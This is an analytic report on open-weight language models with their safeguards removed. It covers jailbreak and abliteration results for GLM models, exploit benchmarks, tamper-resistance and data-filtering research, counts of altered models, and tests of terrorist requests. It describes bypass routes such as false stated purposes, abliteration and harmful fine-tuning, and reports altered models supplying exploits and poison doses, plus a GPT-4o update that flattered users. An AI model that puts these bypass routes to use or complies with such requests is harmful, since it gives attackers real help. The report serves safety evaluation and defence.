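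CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit with no stated malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison.

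The safety nonprofit SaferAI also evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the apparent inconsistency with CAISI's results, since a tester can get a high or low refusal rate from the same model by making a task's purpose more or less obvious.

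Security professionals build exploits for legitimate reasons, and a model trained to refuse all such work would be useless to them. Much of a model's hacking ability is therefore visible even with its safeguards on. This makes the case that refusals hide capability much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, although many of the most striking recent results are about hacking.

### The GLM-5.3 figures

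Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's tests of it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. One was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 produced complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, the model used in Project Glasswing, produced 56, a difference that could easily be chance.

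Anthropic also ran a private test in which a model has to take control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos on 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero, as did GLM-5.2.

The 12% is much lower than some other results on ExploitBench. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had announced a score of 54.4% for the same model. CAISI's July assessment gave Mythos Preview 57%, while Anthropic's count for that model works out at 14%. CAISI gives partial credit for intermediate steps, such as making the browser crash, whereas Anthropic counts only finished exploits. Z.ai presumably gave partial credit too. The 12% is therefore a strict measure, and the gap between it and CAISI's 57% shouldn't reassure anyone.

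GLM-5.3 had safeguards. It refused more than 90% of the requests in standard sets of harmful questions, as well as a directly malicious hacking request. When Anthropic's researchers gave a false purpose for the hacking request, the model engaged 64% of the time. Another simple technique raised this to 92%, and an abliterated version engaged every time.

The last figure applies to one test, though many people have repeated it as though the altered model obeyed every harmful request. Kumari reports that the model still refused about 3% and 2% of the time on two of three broader sets of harmful requests, and Tom's Hardware gives a refusal rate of 6%. Those refusals would hardly slow a determined user, who could ask again.

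Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains when people distrust open-weight ones. But its findings on capability have some outside support. CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.3, published in September, reached broadly similar conclusions, and Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.3 as nearly as good as Anthropic's best model at finding flaws.

### Compliance, capability and uplift

Compliance is how often a model attempts what the user asks, and capability is how often the attempt succeeds. The abliterated GLM-5.3 engaged with every request in one test, but the model family's flagship completed only 12% of the browser exploits. CAISI found that jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's replies, so a user who got past a refusal that way might receive a less useful answer.

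Neither figure measures uplift, which depends on what people could do without the model. Suppose 100 beginners try to plan a difficult laboratory procedure using only a web search, and 20 produce a workable plan. Another 100 have a web search and a safety-removed model, and 23 succeed. The model might comply with every request and get 85% on a biology exam, yet it helps only three people in a hundred. If 60 had succeeded with the model, its compliance and exam scores could have been exactly the same. (These numbers are invented.)

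This is why critics object that many demonstrations of dangerous answers include no comparison with a web search. An alarming reply may contain only what a patient reader could find in an hour. The objection applies to much of the evidence above. Dombrowski and colleagues measured compliance and knowledge, but neither they nor CAISI made a comparison with people using other means. Wallace and colleagues used uplift to beginners as their standard of danger, but they estimated it by comparing the model's test scores with those of experts and other models.

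The study also shows that it can be hard to separate what a model contributes from what the web does. The altered biology model could browse, and most of its improvement came from browsing, which anyone with a search engine can already do, and from no longer refusing. One test partly avoids this problem. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. A good score suggests the model has knowledge that a simple search wouldn't supply, though it doesn't show whether a beginner could act on the advice.

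For hacking, the more natural comparison is with the cost of skilled work. An Anthropic researcher gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 per release, after the fixes had become public but before users received them.

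These prices come closer to measuring uplift than a refusal rate does, because they can be compared with what an expert would charge. They are most informative about attackers who could already direct the work. The researcher who supervised Anthropic's experiment knew which flaws to choose and could presumably recognise a working exploit, while a beginner might have got nothing for the same $20.

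People also disagree about what the comparison should be. A model with its safeguards removed may add a lot compared with a web search, but almost nothing compared with last month's safety-removed model. OpenAI made the second kind of comparison when it asked whether gpt-oss advanced what open-weight models could already do. That is reasonable for judging a single release or a single new removal method. Judging the whole practice of publishing such methods requires a comparison with a web search, since earlier altered models exist only because people published earlier methods.

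### Why the scores can be too low or too high

Removing safeguards can damage a model. Dombrowski and colleagues checked for this by asking harmless trivia questions. An AI grader typically rated answers from models altered through further training 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals'. Larger models were damaged less. A tester who relied only on the multiple-choice scores would have missed the damage. Abliteration made almost no difference to answer quality. Anthropic found that abliterated GLM-5.3 kept broadly similar general ability in science.

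Removing a model's safeguards can change how it behaves even if it keeps its knowledge. One experiment in July 2026 compared ordinary and abliterated versions of two models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, on 21,600 predictions about whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Neither version refuses such questions, so any difference had to be a side effect of removing the safeguards. The abliterated versions predicted rises more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also gave longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own reasoning. Confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen.

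Neither version showed any skill at picking shares, so this experiment doesn't show that abliteration reduces ability, only that it can change more than a model's refusals. On a dangerous task, added optimism might make a model persist until it succeeded or settle too quickly on a wrong answer, so testing an abliterated model could overestimate or underestimate the original's ability.

Lack of effort by testers is often a larger source of error. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours an expert would need. When the firm let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex process five times as much text, that length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Testers who used only the smaller budget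 would have reported less than a third of the longer length.

Wallace and colleagues tried several ways to improve gpt-oss's performance on hacking tasks, including letting it choose among its own attempts, but none raised its score by more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching for flaws in public code can make that many tries, but one trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network probably can't.

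Some testing errors exaggerate a model's ability. The security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined closely, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The model may have recalled some flaws from its training data instead of discovering them, which it could not do with a program it had never seen. Tests on simulated networks can also exaggerate ability, because many of these networks have no security team watching for intruders.

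So a low score is weak evidence of safety when testers put little effort into raising it, and high scores on well-known material are weak evidence of danger. OpenAI's results carry more weight than most low scores because its researchers put a lot of effort into trying to raise them. But the results cover only models tested in 2025, none of which got through the study's simulated networks without hints. A year later, GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and refused none of the tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

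### What open-weight results say about the frontier

Outsiders can remove safeguards only from models whose weights they have, but the most capable models are hosted by companies that keep the weights private. Whether we can use a result on an open-weight model to judge the most capable models depends on how far behind the open-weight models are.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. That lag is longer than the three-month average given in *The Open-Weight Problem*. For hacking, recent estimates of the lag range from about four to seven months. The research group Epoch AI places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best hosted models, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, while CAISI puts the same model about four months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight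 Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models AISI had tested through most of 2025.

Part of the spread comes from the kind of task. On short, specific problems in AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations, but Irregular's results are consistent with it. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test that was not identical.

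A lag of months can mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open-weight models trail by about 5.7 months. On those figures, the best open-weight model at any time can handle tasks about half as long as the best hosted model can. A test on an open-weight model therefore gives a rough minimum for what the leading hosted models can do. If an open-weight model can do something dangerous with its safeguards removed, the leading hosted models very probably could too without theirs.

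The lag is more useful for predicting what open-weight models will be able to do from what hosted models can do now. Within about half a year, anyone will probably be able to use an open-weight model to do what the best hosted models can do today. Removal tests show that safeguards will delay this very little, since several developers released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. AISI therefore describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

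AISI also cautioned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench less than five months after that jump, but one result on one benchmark doesn't show that the lag will stay the same. It could grow if Chinese developers ran short of computing power, or if companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models. Z.ai had already delayed GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for safety work.

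Results from open-weight models are much weaker evidence of how well a hosted model's safeguards work. Users can't abliterate a hosted model, and it has other protections besides refusal training. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A 100% compliance rate for an altered open-weight model therefore doesn't show what a criminal could get from a hosted one.

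These tests also cannot show what an unreleased model can do. Testers can measure the lag only between models they can examine, and a developer may have a stronger one that nobody outside has seen. Even a reliable trend would give only a rough idea of that model's ability, because a new training method can produce a sudden jump in one field and leave another unchanged. Its safety gap is even harder to predict because it depends partly on whether the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data. Only the developer, and any government or outside testers it lets in, can test the model to find out.

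## Has open publication led to stronger safeguards?

Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so publishing a way to remove its safeguards helps defenders mainly by leading to stronger safeguards in later models. For that to happen, developers must learn of the weakness, other researchers must confirm it, and somebody must propose a fix. An independent group must then test the fix, and developers must adopt it. Since 2023, researchers have found and confirmed weaknesses quickly, but most of the proposed fixes failed when outsiders tested them, and few developers report using the more promising ones.

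Safeguards seldom stay weak because developers weren't warned. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the security company Alice reported on altered versions of Google's and Meta's models that answered questions about weapons and malware. Alice had not warned either company beforehand, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of the report. Google replied that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models", so a private warning would have told it little.

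### Training models to resist tampering

By 2024 several groups had shown that a little further training, or a small edit to the weights, could undo a model's refusals. Some researchers responded by trying to build safeguards that would survive such changes. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) proposed a method called TAR, which scrambles how a model handles dangerous topics internally, then trains the model further so that the knowledge is hard to restore. The August 2024 preprint claimed that the safeguards held even after thousands of steps of further training, where a step is one small adjustment to the model's weights. A model protected by another method, RepNoise, still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, according to its developers.

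Four months after the TAR preprint, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested both methods on the models their developers had released. They used only the kinds of attack each method was supposed to withstand and changed the original tests only slightly. Repeating a test with some random variation between runs could be enough to make either defence fail. They also found that models that had supposedly "unlearned" dangerous information often still held it in a form that was easy to recover.

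Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like those made for safes. A common rating certifies that a safe will resist an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know and doesn't imply that nobody can open it. The TAR researchers did narrow their claim. The preprint abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* gave the number of steps as "thousands", and the version published at a conference in 2025 has "hundreds of steps".

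Later tests covered more methods, with similar results. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score somewhat, but even before any attack the TAR model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. (Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.)

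Hossain and colleagues found some protection against a deliberately weakened attack. With careful tuning, one defence cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. None of the defences they tested withstood the full-strength attacks. A safeguard that stops only unskilled attackers could still be useful, but not for long if somebody builds a stronger attack into a tool those attackers can use.

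These defences mostly aim to resist further training, the attack that researchers have studied most, but an attacker may not need to train the model at all. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, reports tests of three models against easier kinds of tampering that involve no training. Harmful responses rose substantially, even in models whose safeguards were meant to resist harmful training.

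### Leaving dangerous material out

The most promising alternative is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then reviewed some of these and restored the harmless ones. This process took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total.

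The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-option test of this knowledge, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

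Even so, 10,000 steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think getting good training material may be the real obstacle for an attacker, because the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. But Casper and colleagues warn that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much a shortage of material would hinder attackers.

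Adding a safeguard after training made the filtered models less able to use dangerous information supplied by a user, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find such text with a search tool, so can the user, and the model then gives the user little extra help. This is a fair point about simple facts, but it is weaker where the user needs help to understand what the search finds.

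Other researchers have built on this work. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression of a subject during training, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Compared with filtering alone, an attacker would need over 20 times as much further training to bring the 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one on medical text. The model is small, and after TAR it would be wise to wait for independent tests. TamperBench covered only defences that make models refuse, so it doesn't establish how well filtering resists tampering.

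Filtering is also much better suited to some dangers than others. It seems to work for specialised knowledge that a model can do without. But a model that can't recognise an attack on a computer system will be poor at defending that system, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can remove the skills for attack without removing those for defence. If it can't, filtering, the best available safeguard, won't apply to hacking.

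### What happened when OpenAI filtered its data

OpenAI also filtered the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, with weaker results. It removed harmful material, especially hazardous biology, and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared them. o4-mini is a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

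This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Halving the biology data is much milder than trying to remove a whole subject, and a large model can probably learn most of what it needs from the remaining half. Casper and colleagues suggest that whether filtering works depends on the details of how a developer does it, and complain that developers rarely publish them. A company can truthfully announce that it filtered its data without showing that the model learned any less.

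### Would an ignorant model be naive?

Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that models trained without dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to notice that someone was using them for "malicious purposes". He said it was "not clear at all" that leaving out harmful data would make a model well behaved.

O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of the training data, then trained the models to be safe. The resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for removing knowledge than for removing inclinations. A model needs precise facts to explain a difficult laboratory procedure, and these come from a small number of documents. It needs no special facts to be abusive or to comply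 with a harmful request, and it may need training on examples of bad behaviour to recognise such behaviour.

The objection looks weaker where the aim is to remove knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes models trained with medical material filtered out and then taught to refuse medical questions. Models filtered with one method refused these questions substantially more often than an unfiltered model, but those filtered with another did slightly worse. A model can apparently learn to recognise a subject it knows little about.

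Another approach is to rewrite the harmful material instead of removing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines to help and explains why. This addresses Ethayarajh's worry, but it makes the model's good behaviour depend on refusals. One of the three models that did badly in the ICML tests had been through safety pretraining.

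Ethayarajh's objection also matters less once somebody has removed the refusals. The altered model may recognise a malicious request and answer it anyway, whereas missing knowledge still hinders an attacker. Recognising malice remains valuable in the unaltered model that most people use. A developer would therefore want to filter out the most dangerous knowledge and also teach the model to refuse.

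### How long repairs take

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which OpenAI could not recall after its release and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Some developers of hosted models also pay people who report jailbreaks.

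With open-weight models, attackers are far quicker than defenders. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Filtering has to happen before or during a model's main training, so a developer that learns of a weakness after release can't use filtering to fix it until the next model. Even then, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that an update to an open-weight model works only if the people who build on it choose to adopt it.

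A safer successor can still limit the harm. Attackers can keep using the old model, but it gradually falls behind newer ones. This works only if all the leading open-weight developers improve their safeguards, because an attacker needs just one capable model without those improvements. The share of harm averted, *f*, therefore depends on the least careful of them as well as on the quality of the research.

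Published weaknesses can also affect whether and how a developer releases a model. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened its hosted service to more people, and released the weights last. Until the weights are released, the developer can fix a fault for everyone.

### What developers have adopted

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025. Six mentioned some safety-related selection of training data, usually in a paragraph or less. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, which is understandable because it had done so badly in tests. Only OpenAI reported that, before release, it had attacked its own model by training it further. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders cannot tell.

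Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5, one of the ten, mentioned none of these safeguards. But in November 2026 the company and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which draws heavily on the published research. The framework describes data filtering as one of the most durable defences available, warns that flawed tests can make safeguards look stronger than they are, and tells developers to attack their own models before releasing them. It is advice to developers and does not describe how Z.ai trained GLM-5.3.

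Developers may also adopt filtering only in part. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters aimed at individual harms to future work. In biology, the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two models that work with genetic and protein data, left material on certain viruses out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the resistance of such models to tampering was still untested when its experiments began.

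### The case for openness about methods

Casper and colleagues argue that releasing weights is not enough, and that researchers and developers should also be open about their methods, tests and risk management. Better safeguards for open-weight models would benefit everyone, but a company that pays for the research gets little of that benefit. The research may fail, and even a successful safeguard will resist only limited tampering. Companies left to themselves will therefore do too little of this research. If they also keep their methods private, other people can't check their claims or build on their results.

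The history of tamper-resistant training supports much of this. Researchers often reported that their safeguards withstood thousands of steps or examples of harmful training, but the best result Casper and colleagues could find in tests by outsiders was several hundred steps. Qi and colleagues could expose the problem because the TAR and RepNoise models were publicly available. If a company had used either method privately and announced that its safeguards were durable, governments might have believed it. O'Brien and colleagues also reported that their own attempt to protect models by teaching them false biology had failed, which a company would have had little reason to reveal.

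Open publication has so far done more to expose weak safeguards than to produce strong ones. Casper and colleagues themselves doubt whether developers can make tampering difficult enough to matter. Their argument for openness is mainly about defences and ways to test them, though it extends to some attack methods because realistic tests need realistic attacks.

### Which improvements came from publication?

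Data filtering predates *Deep Ignorance*. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes filters for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI considered filtering a limited measure at the time and said that most of its effective safety work came after the main training, but it later reused the filters for gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore adopted filtering on its own, but it took *Deep Ignorance*, a public study led by the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, to show that filtering could resist tampering far better than the alternatives.

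Published attacks probably helped prompt that study. O'Brien and colleagues cite many papers in which safeguards added after training were undone, and give this as a reason to intervene earlier. Without those papers, academics might have spent longer trying to improve refusals. A large company could have learned this from its own tests, but university groups and small developers could not have learned it from a company that didn't share its results.

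OpenAI's decision to attack gpt-oss before release is harder to attribute to open publication. Wallace and colleagues cite published removal research as a reason for the test. But OpenAI also had the staff and computing power to discover the problem itself, and it says it has long believed in this kind of testing. Publication may have made the test harder to skip, because by 2025 it was widely known that refusals were easy to remove.

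Publishing attacks also seems to have been most valuable early on. The papers of 2023 and 2024 changed what researchers worked on, and a later attack would probably have to defeat a new kind of defence to have as much influence. Wallace and colleagues also mention publicly available altered models as evidence that the threat is real, but a handful would have been as good evidence as thousands. The researchers who developed and tested these defences ran their own attacks, so withholding ready-made altered models would have hindered them very little.

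## Who uses the published methods, and what harm is known?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusals depend on a single direction inside a model. At first, only specialists could do much with the finding. Hobbyists' code, an automated tool and thousands of ready-made models followed, and each left less work for the next person. By the autumn of 2026, a self-declared neo-Nazi had turned an altered model into an extremist chatbot and was selling access for $14.88, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. The buyers didn't need to know anything about language models.

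### How the skill required fell

Removing safeguards was already cheap when the paper appeared. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that used 2024 technology to undo most of the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. The team did this by training the model further, which takes some expertise. Abliteration doesn't require further training, and hobbyists soon wrote code that applied it to popular open-weight models. Users still had to understand something of how a model was built and check that they hadn't damaged it.

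Heretic, released in November 2025, automates most of this. Its users don't need to understand a model's internal structure or have a budget for retraining, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Financial Times journalists used it in May 2026 to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times. The security company Alice tracked how many stars, or bookmarks, the tool received on the code-sharing site GitHub. Heretic had 17,800 stars in the spring of 2026 and more than 43,000 by the end of November.

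Most people who want an altered model don't need Heretic, because they can download one somebody else made. More than half of the altered models in Sokhansanj's study came in a file format designed for home computers. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, which takes up roughly 16 gigabytes. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, found an altered model that could run on a phone. The neo-Nazi's customers didn't have to install anything difficult either, because he had done the technical work.

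Abliterated versions of new models also appear online sooner than they used to. The average time fell from over 24 days in 2024 to less than three by autumn 2026, according to Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*, which summarises a WIRED article on Tech Against Terrorism's research. The three days is the time until somebody posts an altered version. Some press accounts present it as the time needed to strip a model, but the removal itself can take minutes. Heretic probably explains part of the fall, but few people knew about abliteration in 2024, so some of it would have happened anyway.

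### Counting altered models

Counts of altered models on Hugging Face differ greatly. WXXI News reported over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. Sokhansanj had found 8,608 altered models in September 2025, two months before Heretic's release. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 in late September 2026, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, said in May 2026 that people had made over 3,500 models with it.

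| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 | 2024 | Abliterated models only |
| 8,608 | September 2025 | Repositories found by keyword, whatever the method of removal |
| Over 3,500 | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic, by its developer's count |
| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Abliterated models only |
| Over 29,000 | Late September 2026 | Repositories that advertise a model as uncensored or without safeguards |

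A repository is an online folder that usually holds one model. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", but also for "roleplay", so some of the results may be models for interactive fiction that still refuse dangerous requests. The search also counted repackaged copies. If one person removes a model's safeguards and five others post compressed versions for smaller computers, that adds six repositories to the count for one altered model. A single account held 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories, so the number of separately altered models must have been well below 8,608.

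The 29,000 figure also covers more than abliterated models. In May, the counterterrorism research centre NCITE found that abliterated models outnumbered those altered by other methods. If there were 6,000 to 7,000 abliterated models, the total by NCITE's way of counting was below 14,000. That total could have doubled by September, but a looser definition probably accounts for much of the difference. The 29,000 figure depends on what people advertise, and nobody has tested all of those models to see whether they refuse.

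Only the rise from 600 to over 6,000 compares two counts of the same kind. Heretic may well have caused a large part of that rise. If most of the 3,500 models that Weidmann counted were on Hugging Face, they made up more than half of the abliterated models there. Sokhansanj had also seen growth slow shortly before Heretic came out, and linked this to a shortage of notable new models to alter. But altered models were common before Heretic, and they remained a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face, which held over two million in September 2025.

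### What download figures leave out

Weidmann told the Financial Times in May 2026 that models made with Heretic had been downloaded 13 million times. He later put the figure at over 100 million on Hugging Face alone, according to Head Topics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, a summary of an article by the German publisher heise. Both figures are his own. They suggest that use grew very quickly, but they don't mean that 100 million people have an altered model.

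Hugging Face publishes how many times a model is downloaded, but not how many people download it. Someone who rents computing power may download the same model each time they start a new machine, and a hobbyist may try ten models in an evening and delete them all. The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj studied had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model from Alibaba.

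Other omissions make the figures too low. Hugging Face gave no download count for 837 of the repositories, and people can pass copies on elsewhere. One download can also serve many people if the downloader runs a chatbot for others. Such hosting seemed rare in October 2025, at least on one large service that offers access to many models, where Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529.

Twenty of the more than 1,300 accounts supplied 85.8% of the downloads, and the top five supplied 60.6%. Most appeared to belong to individuals or small groups. So a few dozen people with the necessary skill and patience provide most of the altered models that everyone else uses, as one would expect if many users couldn't make their own.

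Even an exact count of users wouldn't measure how much harm they did. Heretic's second version, released in November 2026, added options to make a model's replies less repetitive and less flattering. The count would include anyone who downloaded a model for its better prose, along with anyone planning a fraud.

### What altered models answer

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice tested altered models. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. An altered version of Llama 3.3 stated a lethal dose of a well-known poison. Alice separately compared six altered models with their originals on 110 dangerous requests in six categories.

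These demonstrations usefully showed that the safeguards had been removed, but the newspaper gave examples instead of an overall score and didn't compare the answers with what a web search would have found. Toxicology reference books list lethal doses, for example, but malicious code and abuse stories are finished products that a search wouldn't necessarily supply. Alice also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI security services.

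Sokhansanj had tested altered models more systematically in 2025, with 50 questions about matters such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. On average, 20 altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the questions, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. Altered models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion. However, smaller models usually contain less knowledge, as Dombrowski and colleagues found when they compared models of different sizes. Users can sometimes get round this limit. Sokhansanj cites researchers who obtained basic ransomware from an uncensored model and then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards.

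Tech Against Terrorism has run the largest tests of terrorist requests. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) reports the first round, which covered 27 models and almost 2,500 questions. The testers asked each question on its own and did not try again after a refusal. They graded whether each response gave a would-be attacker more than an ordinary web search would easily find, and about a third of responses did. The group classed 15% of responses as hedged compliance, in which a model begins by refusing or warning the user and then supplies the content. These may overlap with the third that gave useful help. Two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

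In the much larger autumn round, released in October, the group tested 162 models using 627 requests and ranked 134 of the models. It presented the requests in three ways: the user admitted to being a terrorist, described a secret operation, or claimed to be a safety researcher. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models failed, 51 gave some useful advice and two provisionally passed. Both models that passed were Anthropic's. All 13 abliterated models failed, answering 87% to 92% of requests on average, according to ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026).

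| | July 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 27 | 162 tested, 134 ranked |
| Requests | Almost 2,500 across all models | 627 |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% | 1.9% for standard models |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% | 16.9% for standard models |
| Abliterated models | Two, at 89% and 100% | 13, averaging 87% to 92% |

The two rounds used different models and questions, so the lower compliance rates in the autumn don't mean that models became safer in three months. The July averages also appear to include the two abliterated models, which would add about seven percentage points to an average across 27 models if each had equal weight.

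The autumn headline that only two of 134 models passed also needs careful reading. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, so it could refuse 626 of 627 requests and still fail. That standard may be sensible for such dangerous subjects, since a terrorist needs only one good answer, but it groups a model that made one mistake with an abliterated model that answers nearly everything. The scores for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B show the difference better: 97 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards.

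A standard model answered about one time in six when the user gave a false purpose. An abliterated model answered about five times as often, and its user didn't need a false purpose. That makes it much more convenient, especially for someone who needs answers to many connected questions. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism claims in its autumn report only to have measured whether a model supplied the requested content, not whether anyone could use it.

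### Legitimate uses

People who work against criminals and terrorists have to ask the same questions as the people they want to stop. Noam Schwartz of Alice says altered models can help to catch criminals, as well as imitate attackers for security firms and police forces. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models (2026)* makes a similar case for armed forces, whose members need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. Its researchers built three sets of military questions to measure how often models refuse, tested 31 public models, and tried abliteration on a military model to see whether it would be enough.

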